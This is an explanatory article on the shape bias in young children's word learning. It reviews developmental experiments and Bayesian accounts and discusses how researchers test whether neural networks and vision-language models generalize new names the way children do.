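# The shape bias in children's word learning as a test of how AI models generalize

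## How a learner decides what a new word covers

The shape bias is the tendency of young children to extend an object's name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size. Psychologists measure it with a short game. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a session from 1988 in Bloomington, Indiana. A researcher shows a three-year-old a blue, wooden, U-shaped toy about two inches square and says, "This is a dax." The researcher then brings out seven more toys. Some have the same U-shape but are larger or smaller, some are cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some match the first toy in size and texture but not in shape. The researcher picks up each one and asks, "Is this a dax?"

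When they learn a new word for an object, most young children apply it to other objects of the same shape. Since the 2010s, computer scientists have run versions of this test on neural networks, the programs behind most current AI. These programs learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers called weights. Researchers now use the test to judge whether machines extend what they learn to new cases as people do.

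"Dax" might be a word for U-shaped things, but it might equally mean blue things, wooden things, toys, or only this one toy. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives the example of a child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past. What the child saw fits many possible meanings, including all dogs, all Dalmatians, all mammals, all spotted things, the front half of a dog, and all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse.

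The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its best-known form. A linguist among speakers of an unknown language sees a rabbit run by and hears someone say "gavagai". The word may mean "rabbit", but it could just as well mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing will not help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine held that the reference of any term in any language is indeterminate. To study how children learn words, we need only the weaker claim that the evidence a child has so far does not single out an answer, even if there is one.

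Psychologists have proposed constraints that would limit what a new word could mean. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss two classic ones from Ellen Markman: a new noun refers to a whole object, not a part of it, and it refers to a natural class of things, which rules out a category like "all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse". Many possible meanings remain. A word used for Max could still mean Dalmatian, dog or mammal. In a furniture shop, the same object is both a table and a piece of wood, and English has a word for each.

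### Why a learner needs a bias

Suppose that toys differ in only four ways: they are U-shaped or round, blue or red, wooden or sponge, and small or large. That makes 16 possible toys. If "dax" can stand for any collection of them, it has 2^16, or 65,536, possible meanings. If a child's first example of a dax is the small blue wooden U, that eliminates the half of the meanings that leave it out, and 32,768 remain. Of these, 16,384 include the large red sponge U, which nobody has named for the child yet, and 16,384 do not. The same tie holds for every other unnamed toy, and more examples do not break it. After the child has been told whether each of ten toys is a dax, 64 meanings are left, and each of the six remaining toys falls under 32 of them. A learner that treats all the surviving meanings as equally good therefore has no basis for deciding whether a new toy is a dax.

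The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument about machines in 1980, as Waters and Honenberger (2024) recount in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*. Fitting the examples is never enough to single out one generalization, because others fit them too, so a learner that makes any prediction about new cases must have some further basis for choosing. Mitchell called that basis a bias. It is now called inductive bias, which means whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well.

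Such a bias can work by excluding possible meanings. Suppose the child assumes that a word covers everything that shares certain properties with the example, such as "all U-shaped things" or "all small blue things". Each of the four properties either matters or does not, so only 16 rules fit the first toy. These rules already favour toys that share more properties with the dax. A toy that shares three falls under eight of the rules, while a toy that shares none falls under only one, the rule that everything is a dax. But a toy that matches only in shape falls under two rules, as does a toy that matches only in colour, so a child who says yes to the U-shapes must be giving the shape rule extra weight.

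Bayesian models of learning, which treat beliefs as probabilities, make that weight explicit. Write *h* for a hypothesis about what the word means and *d* for the examples. Then

P(*h* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

A learner's belief in a meaning after seeing examples is proportional to the prior, which is their belief in that meaning beforehand, multiplied by how well the meaning predicts the examples. When two meanings predict the examples equally well, the examples don't change how probable one is relative to the other. A child who starts out three times as confident in "same shape" as in "same colour" is still three times as confident after seeing one dax, and that preference comes entirely from the prior. Xu and Tenenbaum base their theory of word learning on this scheme, in which the learner scores meanings by their probability instead of only ruling them out. Machine-learning researchers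 also use priors. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) notes that an inductive bias can take the form of a prior over the functions a network might compute.

### What the word "bias" does not mean here

In everyday use "bias" usually means prejudice. Waters and Honenberger class racial and gender bias as unequal treatment of people from different groups. An inductive bias treats hypotheses unequally, and there need be no people in the picture. (It can still lead to unfair results, if the generalization it favours happens to be an unfair one.)

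Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, as with a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high. An inductive bias may cause or prevent such errors, depending on whether it suits the learner's environment. Waters and Honenberger warn that a learner's need for some bias doesn't make any particular bias a good one. Among the generalizations that fit any set of examples, at least one gets every new case wrong, and a bias towards that one would be worse than having no preference. No inductive bias is useful for every possible problem, according to a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem. A preference for shape can therefore be good only for some purposes and in some surroundings.

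A toddler may also stare at the shiniest toy or grab the blue one simply because they like it, whatever the adult has asked. That would reflect the toddler's tastes rather than their understanding of the word. The early experiments therefore included a version without a name, which Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues describe in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, their review of thirty years of this research. In this version, the researcher shows the same objects but asks which ones are "alike" instead of which one is a dax. If children choose by shape much more consistently when they have heard a name, the name directs them to shape.

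### The same problem in a machine

A program might learn to sort fruit from photographs in which every apple is red and every pear is green. It could go by colour and call red fruit apples, or go by shape and call round fruit apples. Both rules sort the training pictures perfectly, and both also work on new pictures if the apples are red and the pears green, so a high score on the usual kind of test does not show which rule the program learned. A photograph of a green apple does, because the program will answer "pear" if it goes by colour and "apple" if it goes by shape.

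The program's answer for one green apple is weak evidence of which rule it learned. It may have learned a mixture of the color and shape rules, in which case its answer will depend on how green the apple is and how clear its outline is. It may also have learned to use a cue nobody considered, such as the leaves in the background. To find out, a researcher needs many pictures that vary the cues separately, and has to decide how strong to make each cue. Much of the disagreement about shape in neural networks stems from differences in how researchers make these choices.

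*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives an example of the same difficulty with strings of symbols instead of pictures. Learners find out that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string and have to suggest another. One, thinking of the number line, offers "3,4 -> 5". Another offers "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original.

Large enough networks can easily learn either of the two fruit rules. They can approximate practically any function, a classic result that *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reviews. A test is therefore needed to find out which rule training tends to produce. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a discussion of language models and linguistics, describes the inductive biases of large networks as a collection of soft constraints from many sources, and argues that these matter more than the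 hard limits on what a network can represent.

Two sources of the soft constraints are a network's architecture, meaning how its designers wired it, and the weights it has when it starts on a task. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) reports experiments on both, with 430 models of four general-purpose architectures. The researchers used meta-training, which means training a network on many small tasks until its weights are a good starting point for learning the next one quickly. Differences between architectures shrank after meta-training, and sometimes vanished. But every architecture failed badly on tasks far from anything in the meta-training.

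An inductive bias is supposed to be separate from the data, yet here a network got its bias from data. The definition still works if "the data" means only the examples of the new word. When a network already trained on millions of pictures is shown its first dax, the dax is the data, and whatever remains from the earlier training is part of the bias. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that training can give a network the kind of structure that older accounts had to build in from the start. Children have also learned a lot before they see a dax. By the age of three they know hundreds of words, and they may have noticed that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, call this sort of generalization about generalizations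 an overhypothesis.

### The machines and how researchers question them

The fruit sorter is a small image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most classifiers in this field learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, from "teapot" to "Granny Smith". The network takes a picture as a grid of numbers, one set for each pixel, and uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn them into a score for each category. The weights start out random, so the first scores are random too. The training program compares the scores with the correct label, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes that change. It repeats this batch by batch, going through the whole collection many times. The procedure does not specify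 shape or colour, so the network can use any feature of the pictures that helps it get the label right.

Two architectures come up often, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network applies small filters, often only three pixels wide, across the whole picture. Early filters respond to edges and spots of colour, and later layers combine their responses into larger patterns. The design builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. This assumption is an inductive bias, and it lets convolutional networks learn to classify images from less data than multilayer perceptrons, an older and simpler design that lacks it. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and relates every patch to every other, even those in opposite corners, from the first layer on.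 However, it has to learn from data much of what a convolutional network gets from its design.

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Usually one part converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these along with the words of the question. Chatbots that can discuss a photograph are vision-language models.

An ordinary classifier has no way to answer "Is this a dax?", since "dax" is not among its 1,000 categories. Researchers get round this by looking inside. Shortly before a network produces its scores, it has condensed the picture into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the picture, or embedding. In ResNet-50, a popular convolutional network, the list has 2,048 entries. Pictures that the network treats as similar have similar lists, and the common measure of this is cosine similarity:

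cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a* when drawn as an arrow. The result is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose, with lists of only two numbers, that the dax is (3, 4), a toy of the same shape is (4, 3) and a toy of the same colour is (5, 0). The dax's similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, to the shape match and 15/25, or 0.6, to the colour match. Because the dax is closer to the toy of the same shape, a researcher can count this as the network choosing shape. It is debatable whether this is the same sort of choice as a child's, because the comparison doesn't involve a name.

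A researcher can use the name with a vision-language model. The prompt contains a picture of the toy, the sentence "This is a dax", and then pictures of other toys with the question of which one is also a dax. If the model picks up the new word from the prompt, it does so by in-context learning, which means acquiring a word or a task from examples in the input without any change to the model's weights. The model, like the child, has to learn from one example, whereas an image classifier learns through changes to its weights over many rounds of training.

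Inductive biases also matter for AI systems, because the people who build and instruct them can give only a limited number of examples of what they want. In cases the examples do not cover, a system's behaviour depends on its inductive biases. If those biases resembled human ones, the system might more often do what people meant. Three questions remain: whether current models extend a new name as children do, whether training can make them do so if they do not, and whether such training is desirable.

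## The shape bias in children and its limits

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones, the psychologists behind the session in Bloomington, published the first report of the shape bias in 1988. They tested two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. In their procedure, called the novel noun test, the researcher asked about the toys one by one or sometimes held up two for the child to choose between. All three age groups extended the name to toys of the same shape. Yoshida and Smith report in *Known and Novel Noun Extensions* (2003) that children did so even when the new toy was metal mesh instead of wood, or a hundred times the size of the original.

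### What the name adds

In the control version, the researcher used no name and only asked which toys went together, and the children did not show the same preference for shape.

Potrzeba, Fein and Naigles (2015), in *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children and children with autism*, measured how naming an object affects toddlers' attention to its shape, using a version of the test that requires no pointing. They showed videos to 35 typically developing toddlers at home on four visits, four months apart, starting at an average age of 20 months. In one sequence, a yellow toy boat moved back and forth and disappeared, and then an orange boat of the same shape and a yellow kitchen tool appeared side by side. When a voice asked "Which one looks the same?", the toddlers spent about half their looking time on the shape match (47% to 51% at each visit, averaged over all the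 toys). When the voice had called the boat a dax and asked "Where's the dax?", they spent 55% to 57% of their looking time on the shape match.

The difference is small, but it appeared at every visit. These figures are shares of looking time, so 57% is not the proportion of toddlers who would have picked the shape match. The trials with a name always came after those without, so the toddlers had already seen the toys once, which might have affected where they looked. But autistic children in the study saw the trials in the same order and showed no such rise.

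Other results make the role of the name less clear. In *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, three-year-olds also chose by shape when the researcher used no name and asked for an object of the same kind. The question "Which ones are alike?" allows any sort of similarity, while a name and the word "kind" both refer to categories. The control condition therefore shows that children don't go by shape in every comparison, but not that they need to hear a name to choose by shape. Psychologists still disagree about whether the preference is specific to words or applies to categories in general.

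### How the preference develops

Toddlers do not start out with a strong shape bias. Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns* summarises a 2004 study in which Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith tested eight children every three weeks. The children had a median age of 17 months, and each said fewer than 25 nouns at the start. As they learned more nouns, they began to choose by shape in the test and to learn new nouns faster outside it. With only eight children, at an age when almost everything about a toddler is growing, the study can't show which change caused which. But larger samples also show the link with vocabulary. According to the review by Kucker and colleagues, the number of words a child says predicts the shape bias better than the child's age does.

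Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning*, measured the shape bias over the period when it strengthens, roughly from 18 to 24 months. Toddlers saw a new object, heard its name, and chose among three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. A child who guessed would pick the shape match a third of the time. Ten children followed from 18 months picked the shape match on 50% of trials in their first session and 69% in their last, about five months later. Over the same period, their average vocabulary grew from 52 to 213 nouns.

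The same toddlers took a second test, in which they had to recognise familiar things from grey Styrofoam models. Each model consisted of two to four simple blocks, arranged like the main parts of an object such as a truck or an ice cream. Yee and colleagues counted at least five correct answers out of eight as a pass on either test. In a separate group of 55 toddlers, most of those who passed the shape bias test also passed the model test: 80% of those with the smallest vocabularies, 70% of the middle group and 92% of those with the largest. But among toddlers with the smallest vocabularies, only a third of those who passed the model test also passed the shape bias test.

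This order is surprising, because the shape bias test looks easier. Its correct toy has exactly the same shape as the dax, whereas recognizing a truck in a few grey blocks requires knowing what trucks in general look like. Yee and colleagues suggest that toddlers first work out the shape that all trucks share, or all chairs. Only after doing this for many categories can they notice that names tend to go with shape, the overhypothesis from the previous section. The results fit this account, but they are evidence only about which ability comes first. Even the order is a little uncertain for the ten children followed over time. On average they passed the model test at session 4.8 and the shape bias test at session 6.2, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

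Some infants seem to use shape earlier than this. Graham and Poulin-Dubois, in *Infants' reliance on shape to generalize novel labels to animate and inanimate objects*, reported this reliance and found it unrelated to the infants' vocabulary size. Bakopoulou et al. (2023), however, found that vocabulary size was related to which properties children attend to when they hear an object's name. These studies used different procedures, and a less demanding test may detect a weaker form of the same preference.

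### Where shape gives way

Names for substances are the clearest exception. Nancy Soja's doctoral thesis, *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, reports three experiments in which two-year-olds learned new words for unfamiliar objects and non-solid substances. When the word named an object, they chose another object of the same shape and size, even though its substance and colour were different. When it named a non-solid substance, such as cream, they chose more of the same substance and ignored changes in its shape, its size and the number of pieces.

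The grammar of the sentence matters too. English speakers say "a cup" but "some milk" because *cup* is a count noun and *milk* is a mass noun. Kucker and colleagues report that children who hear "a dax" go by shape whether the thing is solid or not. "Some dax" turns English-speaking children towards material, but only when the thing is non-solid. Grammar therefore matters most for non-solid things, and it probably does not create the distinction between objects and substances. Barner and Snedeker (2006) point out that Japanese has no count nouns, yet Japanese two-year-olds also extend names differently for solid objects and non-solid substances. Adjectives are another exception to the shape bias. Landau, Smith and Jones (1992) found that five-year-olds extended new adjectives by texture, even though the objects were unfamiliar.

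Eyes on an object can also change how children extend its name. In an experiment that Jones, Smith and Landau published in 1991, three-year-olds extended the name of an ordinary new object by shape alone. When the object had eyes, they extended the name only to things that matched it in both shape and texture. This makes sense if they took it for an animal, since a wooden duck and a real duck have a similar shape but different textures. English-speaking two-year-olds go by shape even when the object has eyes or shoes, according to Kucker and colleagues, but Japanese two-year-olds already use both shape and texture. One possible reason is that Japanese has two verbs for "there is", *iru* for living things and *aru* for the rest, so its speakers mark the difference all the time. In another experiment, the only hint that an object was an animal was four short pipe cleaners, which were possible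 limbs. Japanese-speaking children who heard these verbs extended the name only to objects that matched in shape and texture, while English-speaking children who saw the same objects went by shape.

Children can also extend a name according to what an object is for. *The role of the structure of parts and of the overall object shape* (2006) reports an experiment in which three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults learned the name and function of an object with two parts, each suited to a different use. They then saw objects that had only one of the parts. Even the younger children extended the name to an object with the part needed for the function they had learned, but not to objects with the other part or with a version of the needed part that could not do the job. Overall shape would have given them little reason to prefer one of these incomplete objects to another. However, the children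 kept closer to the look of the original than the adults did.

These children were all learning new names. Yoshida and Smith instead tested familiar names on unfamiliar objects, with 20 English-speaking children in Bloomington and 20 Japanese-speaking children in Niigata, most of them around three years old. The objects were deliberately ambiguous, such as a green clay form that could just about pass for either an egg or a pickle. When the name belonged to a category defined mainly by shape, such as "egg", the children relied on shape. When colour or material mattered more to the category, as for "pickle", their preference for shape weakened. Yoshida and Smith conclude that children who hear a familiar name attend to whatever matters for its category, while children who hear a new name attend to shape, the property that matters most often across the nouns they know.

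The shape bias is easier to see as a mistake when familiar objects are given new names. Yoshida and Smith describe a 1994 experiment by Imai, Gentner and Uchida in which children saw a picture of a birthday cake and learned that a puppet called it a dax. They could then choose a pie, a birthday present, or a top hat, which was similar in shape to the cake. Three-year-olds tended to choose the hat, while five-year-olds tended to choose the pie, as an adult probably would.

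#### A second example

Even a three-year-old can generalize a word by something other than shape after seeing a second example. In one experiment with four-year-olds, researchers called an apple a "blicket" and asked whether a balloon or a banana was also a blicket. Most children chose the balloon. When the researchers called both an apple and a pear blickets, most chose the banana.

In *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format in a novel noun generalization task*, Lagarrigue and Thibaut (2025) tested 300 French children aged three to six with invented objects printed in grey on cards. After seeing one object with a made-up name, such as "dajo", the children chose between a card with the same shape and a card with the same surface pattern. They chose the pattern 20% of the time. When they saw two dajos that shared a pattern but differed in shape, they chose the pattern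 61% of the time. Telling them that the second object was *not* a dajo had little effect, and they chose the pattern 25% of the time.

| What the child saw first | Pattern choices, easily distinguished objects | Pattern choices, similar-looking objects |
|---|---|---|
| One dajo | 11% | 30% |
| A dajo and something that is not a dajo | 18% | 32% |
| Two dajos with the same pattern | 68% | 54% |

Adults rated the objects in the last column as more similar to one another in both shape and pattern. With these objects, the children chose at about chance even after seeing two dajos. Children could see the patterns well enough. When Lagarrigue and Thibaut replaced the shape match with an unrelated object, another 60 children chose the matching pattern between 81% and 97% of the time, depending on their age and the set of objects.

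In the Bayesian terms of the previous section, the second dajo should rule out the meaning "things of this shape", because a meaning that excludes one of the examples has zero probability. A strict learner would then choose the pattern almost every time, unless it thought a dajo could have either of two shapes. The children still chose shape in 39% of cases. They may have failed to compare the two examples, or remembered only one. Stansbury, Witt and colleagues (2024), in *How children generalize novel nouns*, found some support for this by recording the eye movements of children aged five to eight. The children learned one name for two things, such as a bracelet and a watch, then had to pick another thing of the same kind over distractors such as a look-alike. How they compared the pictures early in the trial predicted how well they did.

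### Differences between children

The autistic children in the study by Potrzeba and colleagues were two to three and a half years old at the start, with language at about the same level as the typically developing toddlers'. The researchers tested them at six visits, the last at an average age of about four and a half. As a group, the children never looked reliably longer at the shape match when they heard a name, and they had no preference for colour either. The videos required them to remember the first toy after it had gone, but this can't fully explain the result, since the same children did well in other video tests that demanded as much memory.

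Individual children varied a good deal around the group average. Of the 32 autistic children, 13 showed a shape bias at more than half of their visits, compared with 28 of the 35 typically developing children. Autistic children with larger vocabularies at the first visit tended to have a stronger shape bias at the second and sixth visits. In another study, which the website Behaviorist Book Club summarises, autistic children with more advanced language chose by shape only when the researcher named the toy, and those with less advanced language never chose by shape. Typically developing children chose by shape with or without a name, which is another sign that the no-name control gives different results in different studies.

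The evidence is mixed on late talkers, children who say far fewer words than most others their age. Kucker and colleagues cite experiments in which these children had at best a very weak shape bias, and some strongly preferred texture. They also cite a later study in which late talkers had a robust shape bias for solid objects. The bias may depend on which words a child knows as well as how many. Most early nouns name solid things with a characteristic shape, like *ball* and *chair*, but some, like *chalk* and *ice*, name solid things grouped by material. Children who know more nouns like *chalk* and *ice* are less likely to extend a new name to objects of the same shape.

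"The human bias" is therefore a loose phrase. It usually means the average answer of typically developing children of about two or three, in one language, who have just heard a new name for a new object. Five-year-olds answer differently about the birthday cake, and Japanese and American two-year-olds differ over things with eyes. Yee and colleagues recruited their participants in a small Midwestern city, Potrzeba and colleagues in the north-eastern United States, and Lagarrigue and Thibaut in the middle-class districts of a French city. All these places are full of manufactured goods, which tend to have standard shapes. Children who grow up among fewer such goods might well make a different first guess about a new word, and we could not find out by running more experiments in Indiana.

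### How well the finding holds up

Kucker and colleagues, who include Linda Smith, one of the original experimenters, acknowledge that the 1988 experiment would not meet current standards for sample size and statistical power. They base their confidence in the shape bias on the next thirty years of experiments, which confirm that young children tend to extend new names for solid objects by shape. Those experiments also link this tendency to language learning outside the laboratory. For example, children with a stronger shape bias go on to learn nouns faster, as do toddlers whom researchers have taught early to attend to shape.

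The size of the effect depends heavily on the procedure. Samuelson and colleagues found in 2009 that when children had to choose one of two objects, they extended names for soft, deformable things by shape. When the researcher held up one object at a time and asked "Is this a dax?", children of the same age and vocabulary also said yes to objects that matched only in material. A child who thinks both objects might be daxes can say so in a yes/no test but has to pick one in a forced choice, which can make a mild preference for shape look like a firm rule.

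Children's shape bias also varies with the warm-up task, the setting and the objects. In a 2007 experiment, children who began by matching a rubber duck to another duck were more likely to go by shape when the new objects appeared, while those who began by matching balls of Play-Doh were more likely to go by material. Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair, where they usually eat, went by material more than those at an ordinary table. Potrzeba and colleagues cite work in which toddlers had a stronger shape bias for simple objects of one colour than for complex objects of several colours, and laboratory objects are often simple.

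A study can also fail to find the bias because it tested too few children. An earlier study used the same videos as Potrzeba and colleagues but tested about half as many children, and it found no shape bias in typically developing toddlers until they were 24 months old. Potrzeba and colleagues found one at 20 months with their larger sample.

Kucker and colleagues argue that all this variation supports a single explanation, in which children learn regularities from the words and situations they have met, and different tests draw on different regularities. The highchair result fits this explanation well. However, an explanation that can account for every failed replication afterwards is hard to prove wrong, and it would be more convincing if it predicted which changes would weaken the bias and by how much. The basic effect does not depend on that explanation. But the variation does rule out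 a single figure for how strongly children prefer shape, which would have been useful for comparing them with a machine.

### What a model would have to do to match children

A model that generalizes new names as young children do would have to meet the following conditions:

- After one example of an unfamiliar, solid, lifeless object with a new count noun, it extends the noun to objects of the same shape over rivals that match in colour, texture or size. It does this more than when the question is only which objects look alike.
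- For a non-solid substance with a mass noun, it goes by material.
- For a thing that seems to be alive, it requires a match in texture as well as shape. This is the pattern of English-speaking three-year-olds, and a model of younger ones should go by shape.
- If it has learned what the object is for, it withholds the name from objects that cannot do the job.
- If a second example has the same name but a different shape, it shifts towards what the two examples share.

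A network that chose the shape match every time would meet only the first half of the first condition. It would also be more consistent than the toddlers in Yee and colleagues' study, who at almost two years old still chose another object in about 30% of trials. In a fair comparison, researchers would give the model and the children the same objects and question, and report the children's ages and language.

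## How a preference for shape can be learned from words

Toddlers choose by shape more often as they learn more nouns, and psychologists have two main explanations. Linda Smith and her colleagues hold that children learn a habit of attention. Most of children's first nouns name things that are similar in shape, so hearing a name comes to draw their attention to shape automatically. Paul Bloom and Gil Diesendruck hold that children expect a noun to name a kind of thing, and go by shape because it is usually a good clue to an object's kind. Ellen Markman similarly proposes that children take a new noun to refer to a natural class of things.

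On either account, a child could learn the preference from experience. The accounts differ on whether the child has learned a link between names and shape or a belief about objects that would hold even if nobody named them.

### Habits of attention and beliefs about kinds

Children's early vocabulary seems well suited to training them to attend to shape. By 30 months, children can on average say the names of 197 solid objects but only 14 non-solid substances, 12 of them foods or drinks, as Perry, Custode and colleagues (2022) report in *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration of Solid Objects and Nonsolid Substances*. A child who picks up regularities from these nouns should soon develop a strong preference for shape with solid things, and only later a weaker preference for material with substances, and the two preferences do appear in that order. Yoshida and Smith found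 that children also attend to different properties when they hear different familiar names, such as colour and material for "pickle". Each name may have trained their attention separately, but a child who simply knows what pickles are would attend to the same properties.

The best evidence that children rely on beliefs about kinds comes from tests in which the object is not named. *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* reports that two-year-olds, like three-year-olds, chose by shape when the researcher asked for another object of the same kind. Children also used shape to decide which objects shared a property relevant to category membership. If the shape bias were only a habit triggered by names, it should not have appeared in these tests.

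Three-year-olds can drop the preference when they learn what an object's maker intended. In *Children's reliance on creator's intent in extending names for artifacts*, Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom (2003) found that the shape bias disappeared when they showed children two objects and explained why they had the same shape even though their makers intended them to be different kinds of thing. Adults reason the same way about a money box shaped like a house. In a second experiment, children saw three objects, one of which had a new name. Children who heard nothing about what the objects were for extended the name by shape, as did those who heard what the named object could do. Only children who heard the intended function of all three objects extended the name by function. Diesendruck and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds go by shape because it suggests what an object's maker meant it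 to be.

These results are hard to explain if a name directs attention to shape regardless of what else the child knows. Someone who defends the learned-attention account could answer that an explanation also directs attention, and that three-year-olds have had time to learn much more than a simple link between names and shape. What a three-year-old understands may also differ from what started the preference a year or more earlier, so researchers have to study younger children to find out how it starts.

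### Teaching toddlers to go by shape

If learning nouns trains children to attend to shape, teaching toddlers a few nouns for things that share a shape should produce the preference early. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* with 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to extend new names by shape consistently. Half of them came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and learned four made-up names: "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The experimenter, a parent and the child played with each pair for five minutes, and the experimenter named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out a third object with a different shape, said, for example, that it was not a wif, and put it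 away.

In the eighth week, the children saw one of the training objects, heard its name and had to pick another object with that name from three new ones. One matched it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time, while untrained children chose it 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In the ninth week, the names and all the objects were new. The trained children still chose the shape match 70% of the time, while the untrained children chose it 34% of the time.

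The eighth-week test required a first-order generalization about a single category, such as that wifs have a particular shape. The ninth-week test required a second-order generalization about categories in general, that things with the same name have the same shape. This second kind of generalization is called an overhypothesis, and the toddlers had apparently learned it from eight objects.

The training seems to have helped the children outside the laboratory too. Parents filled in a checklist of the words their child could say, at the start and again eight weeks later. The trained children gained an average of 41 object names and the untrained children 14, but the groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

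Parents who had watched the training might have practised naming things at home, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment with 24 new children in three groups and six weekly sessions. The first group had the same training as before. The second group played with the same pairs of objects but heard no names, only remarks like "here is one, here is another". The third group learned four names, but two names each covered objects of the same colour and the other two each covered objects of the same texture, so the children had no single property to rely on.

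| Training | Choices by the trained property, familiar categories | Choices by shape, new names and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Names for four shape categories | 66% | 65% |
| The same objects without names | 62% | 32% |
| Names for two colour and two texture categories | 67% | 34% |

All three groups learned their own categories, but only the first group went on to extend new names by shape. These children also learned object names faster at home than the other two groups. Parents in the third group had heard just as much naming, so practice at home is an unlikely explanation.

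Smith and colleagues take the second group's results as evidence that names are necessary. Children who played with the objects without hearing names noticed that the objects in each pair shared a shape, but did not conclude anything about names in general. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children never realised each pair was meant to be a category, and may only have learned that the shapes of these particular objects were worth noticing. A researcher could check this by telling children that the two objects are "the same kind of thing" without naming them. If the children then went by shape with new objects, the belief about kinds would be enough without names.

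Each group had only eight children, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Trained children also did worse on the familiar categories the second time (66%, down from 88%). The training was more regular than ordinary experience, because things that share an everyday noun do not always share a shape, and parents do not usually present objects in matching pairs.

Perry and colleagues point out that nobody has explained how children first learn in everyday life that shape matters for each individual category, such as cups. They used head-worn cameras to record 14 young children and their caregivers playing with new objects and substances. When caregivers named a solid object while the child was handling and looking at it, the child was more likely to recognise the name afterwards. But this kind of naming was not associated with extending the name correctly to other things.

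### Teaching function instead

Smith and colleagues expected that children could learn to rely on any property that consistently organised their categories. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) tested this with function in *Beyond the Shape of Things*. They recruited 24 infants aged 17 months and trained half of them once a week for seven weeks. Two objects with the same name now differed in shape and colour but did the same job. Kivs cut Play-Doh, for example, and daxes picked up flowers with magnets. The experimenter demonstrated each function and showed the infants an object that looked like a kiv but could not cut. The other 12 infants played with the same objects without hearing the names or seeing what the objects could do.

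In the tests, all the infants saw demonstrations of what each object could do. They then chose among three objects, one matching the named object in function, one in shape and one in colour. With the trained names, infants in the training group chose the function match 57% of the time, compared with 38% in the control group. With new names, objects and functions, the figures were 58% and 40%. Infants can therefore learn an overhypothesis about function well before their second birthday, although children do not usually prefer function until years later.

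The control group received neither the names nor the demonstrations during training, so it is unclear whether the infants needed the names. But the study is evidence against one explanation of why shape comes first, that the idea of function is too difficult for infants. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues propose instead that shape is easier to perceive. A child can see an object's shape at a glance but can see its function only when someone uses it. They think this explanation is compatible with both learned attention and beliefs about kinds.

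The function training did not clearly speed up vocabulary growth. Infants in the training group gained about 80 words and the control group about 59, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups of 12. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues note that their control group had already begun to prefer shape, unlike the untrained children in the 2002 study. Since a spoon can be recognised from either its shape or its use, a preference for function may not have given the trained infants any advantage.

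Such training seems to have limits. In an earlier experiment, Larissa Samuelson used a similar procedure to try to teach 15- to 20-month-olds to extend names by material, but it did not work. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues suggest that infants acquire only the preferences their everyday experience strongly supports, though Kemp and colleagues leave open the possibility that more training would have worked.

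### The mathematics of learning an overhypothesis

Kemp and colleagues use a hierarchical Bayesian model to explain how eight objects could be enough to teach a child something about all categories. Such a model learns about individual categories and about categories in general at the same time. They introduce it with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose you empty several bags of marbles and find that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you would expect the rest of that bag to be black, because you have learned from the earlier bags that the marbles in each bag are all the same colour. In word learning, a bag corresponds to a name, the marbles to the things with that name, and their colour to a feature such as shape.

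For each feature, the model describes a category by a list of proportions, θ. If 90% of daxes are U-shaped and 10% are round, then θ for the shape of daxes is (0.9, 0.1). The model draws this list from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over lists of proportions:

θ ~ Dirichlet(αβ)

Here β is the base distribution, which gives the average share of each value across all categories. The concentration, α, determines how closely individual categories follow that average. When α is small, each category consists almost entirely of one value, like a bag of black marbles, while a large α means that every category contains roughly the same mixture. A learner with a shape bias has a small α for shape and a large α for colour, texture and size.

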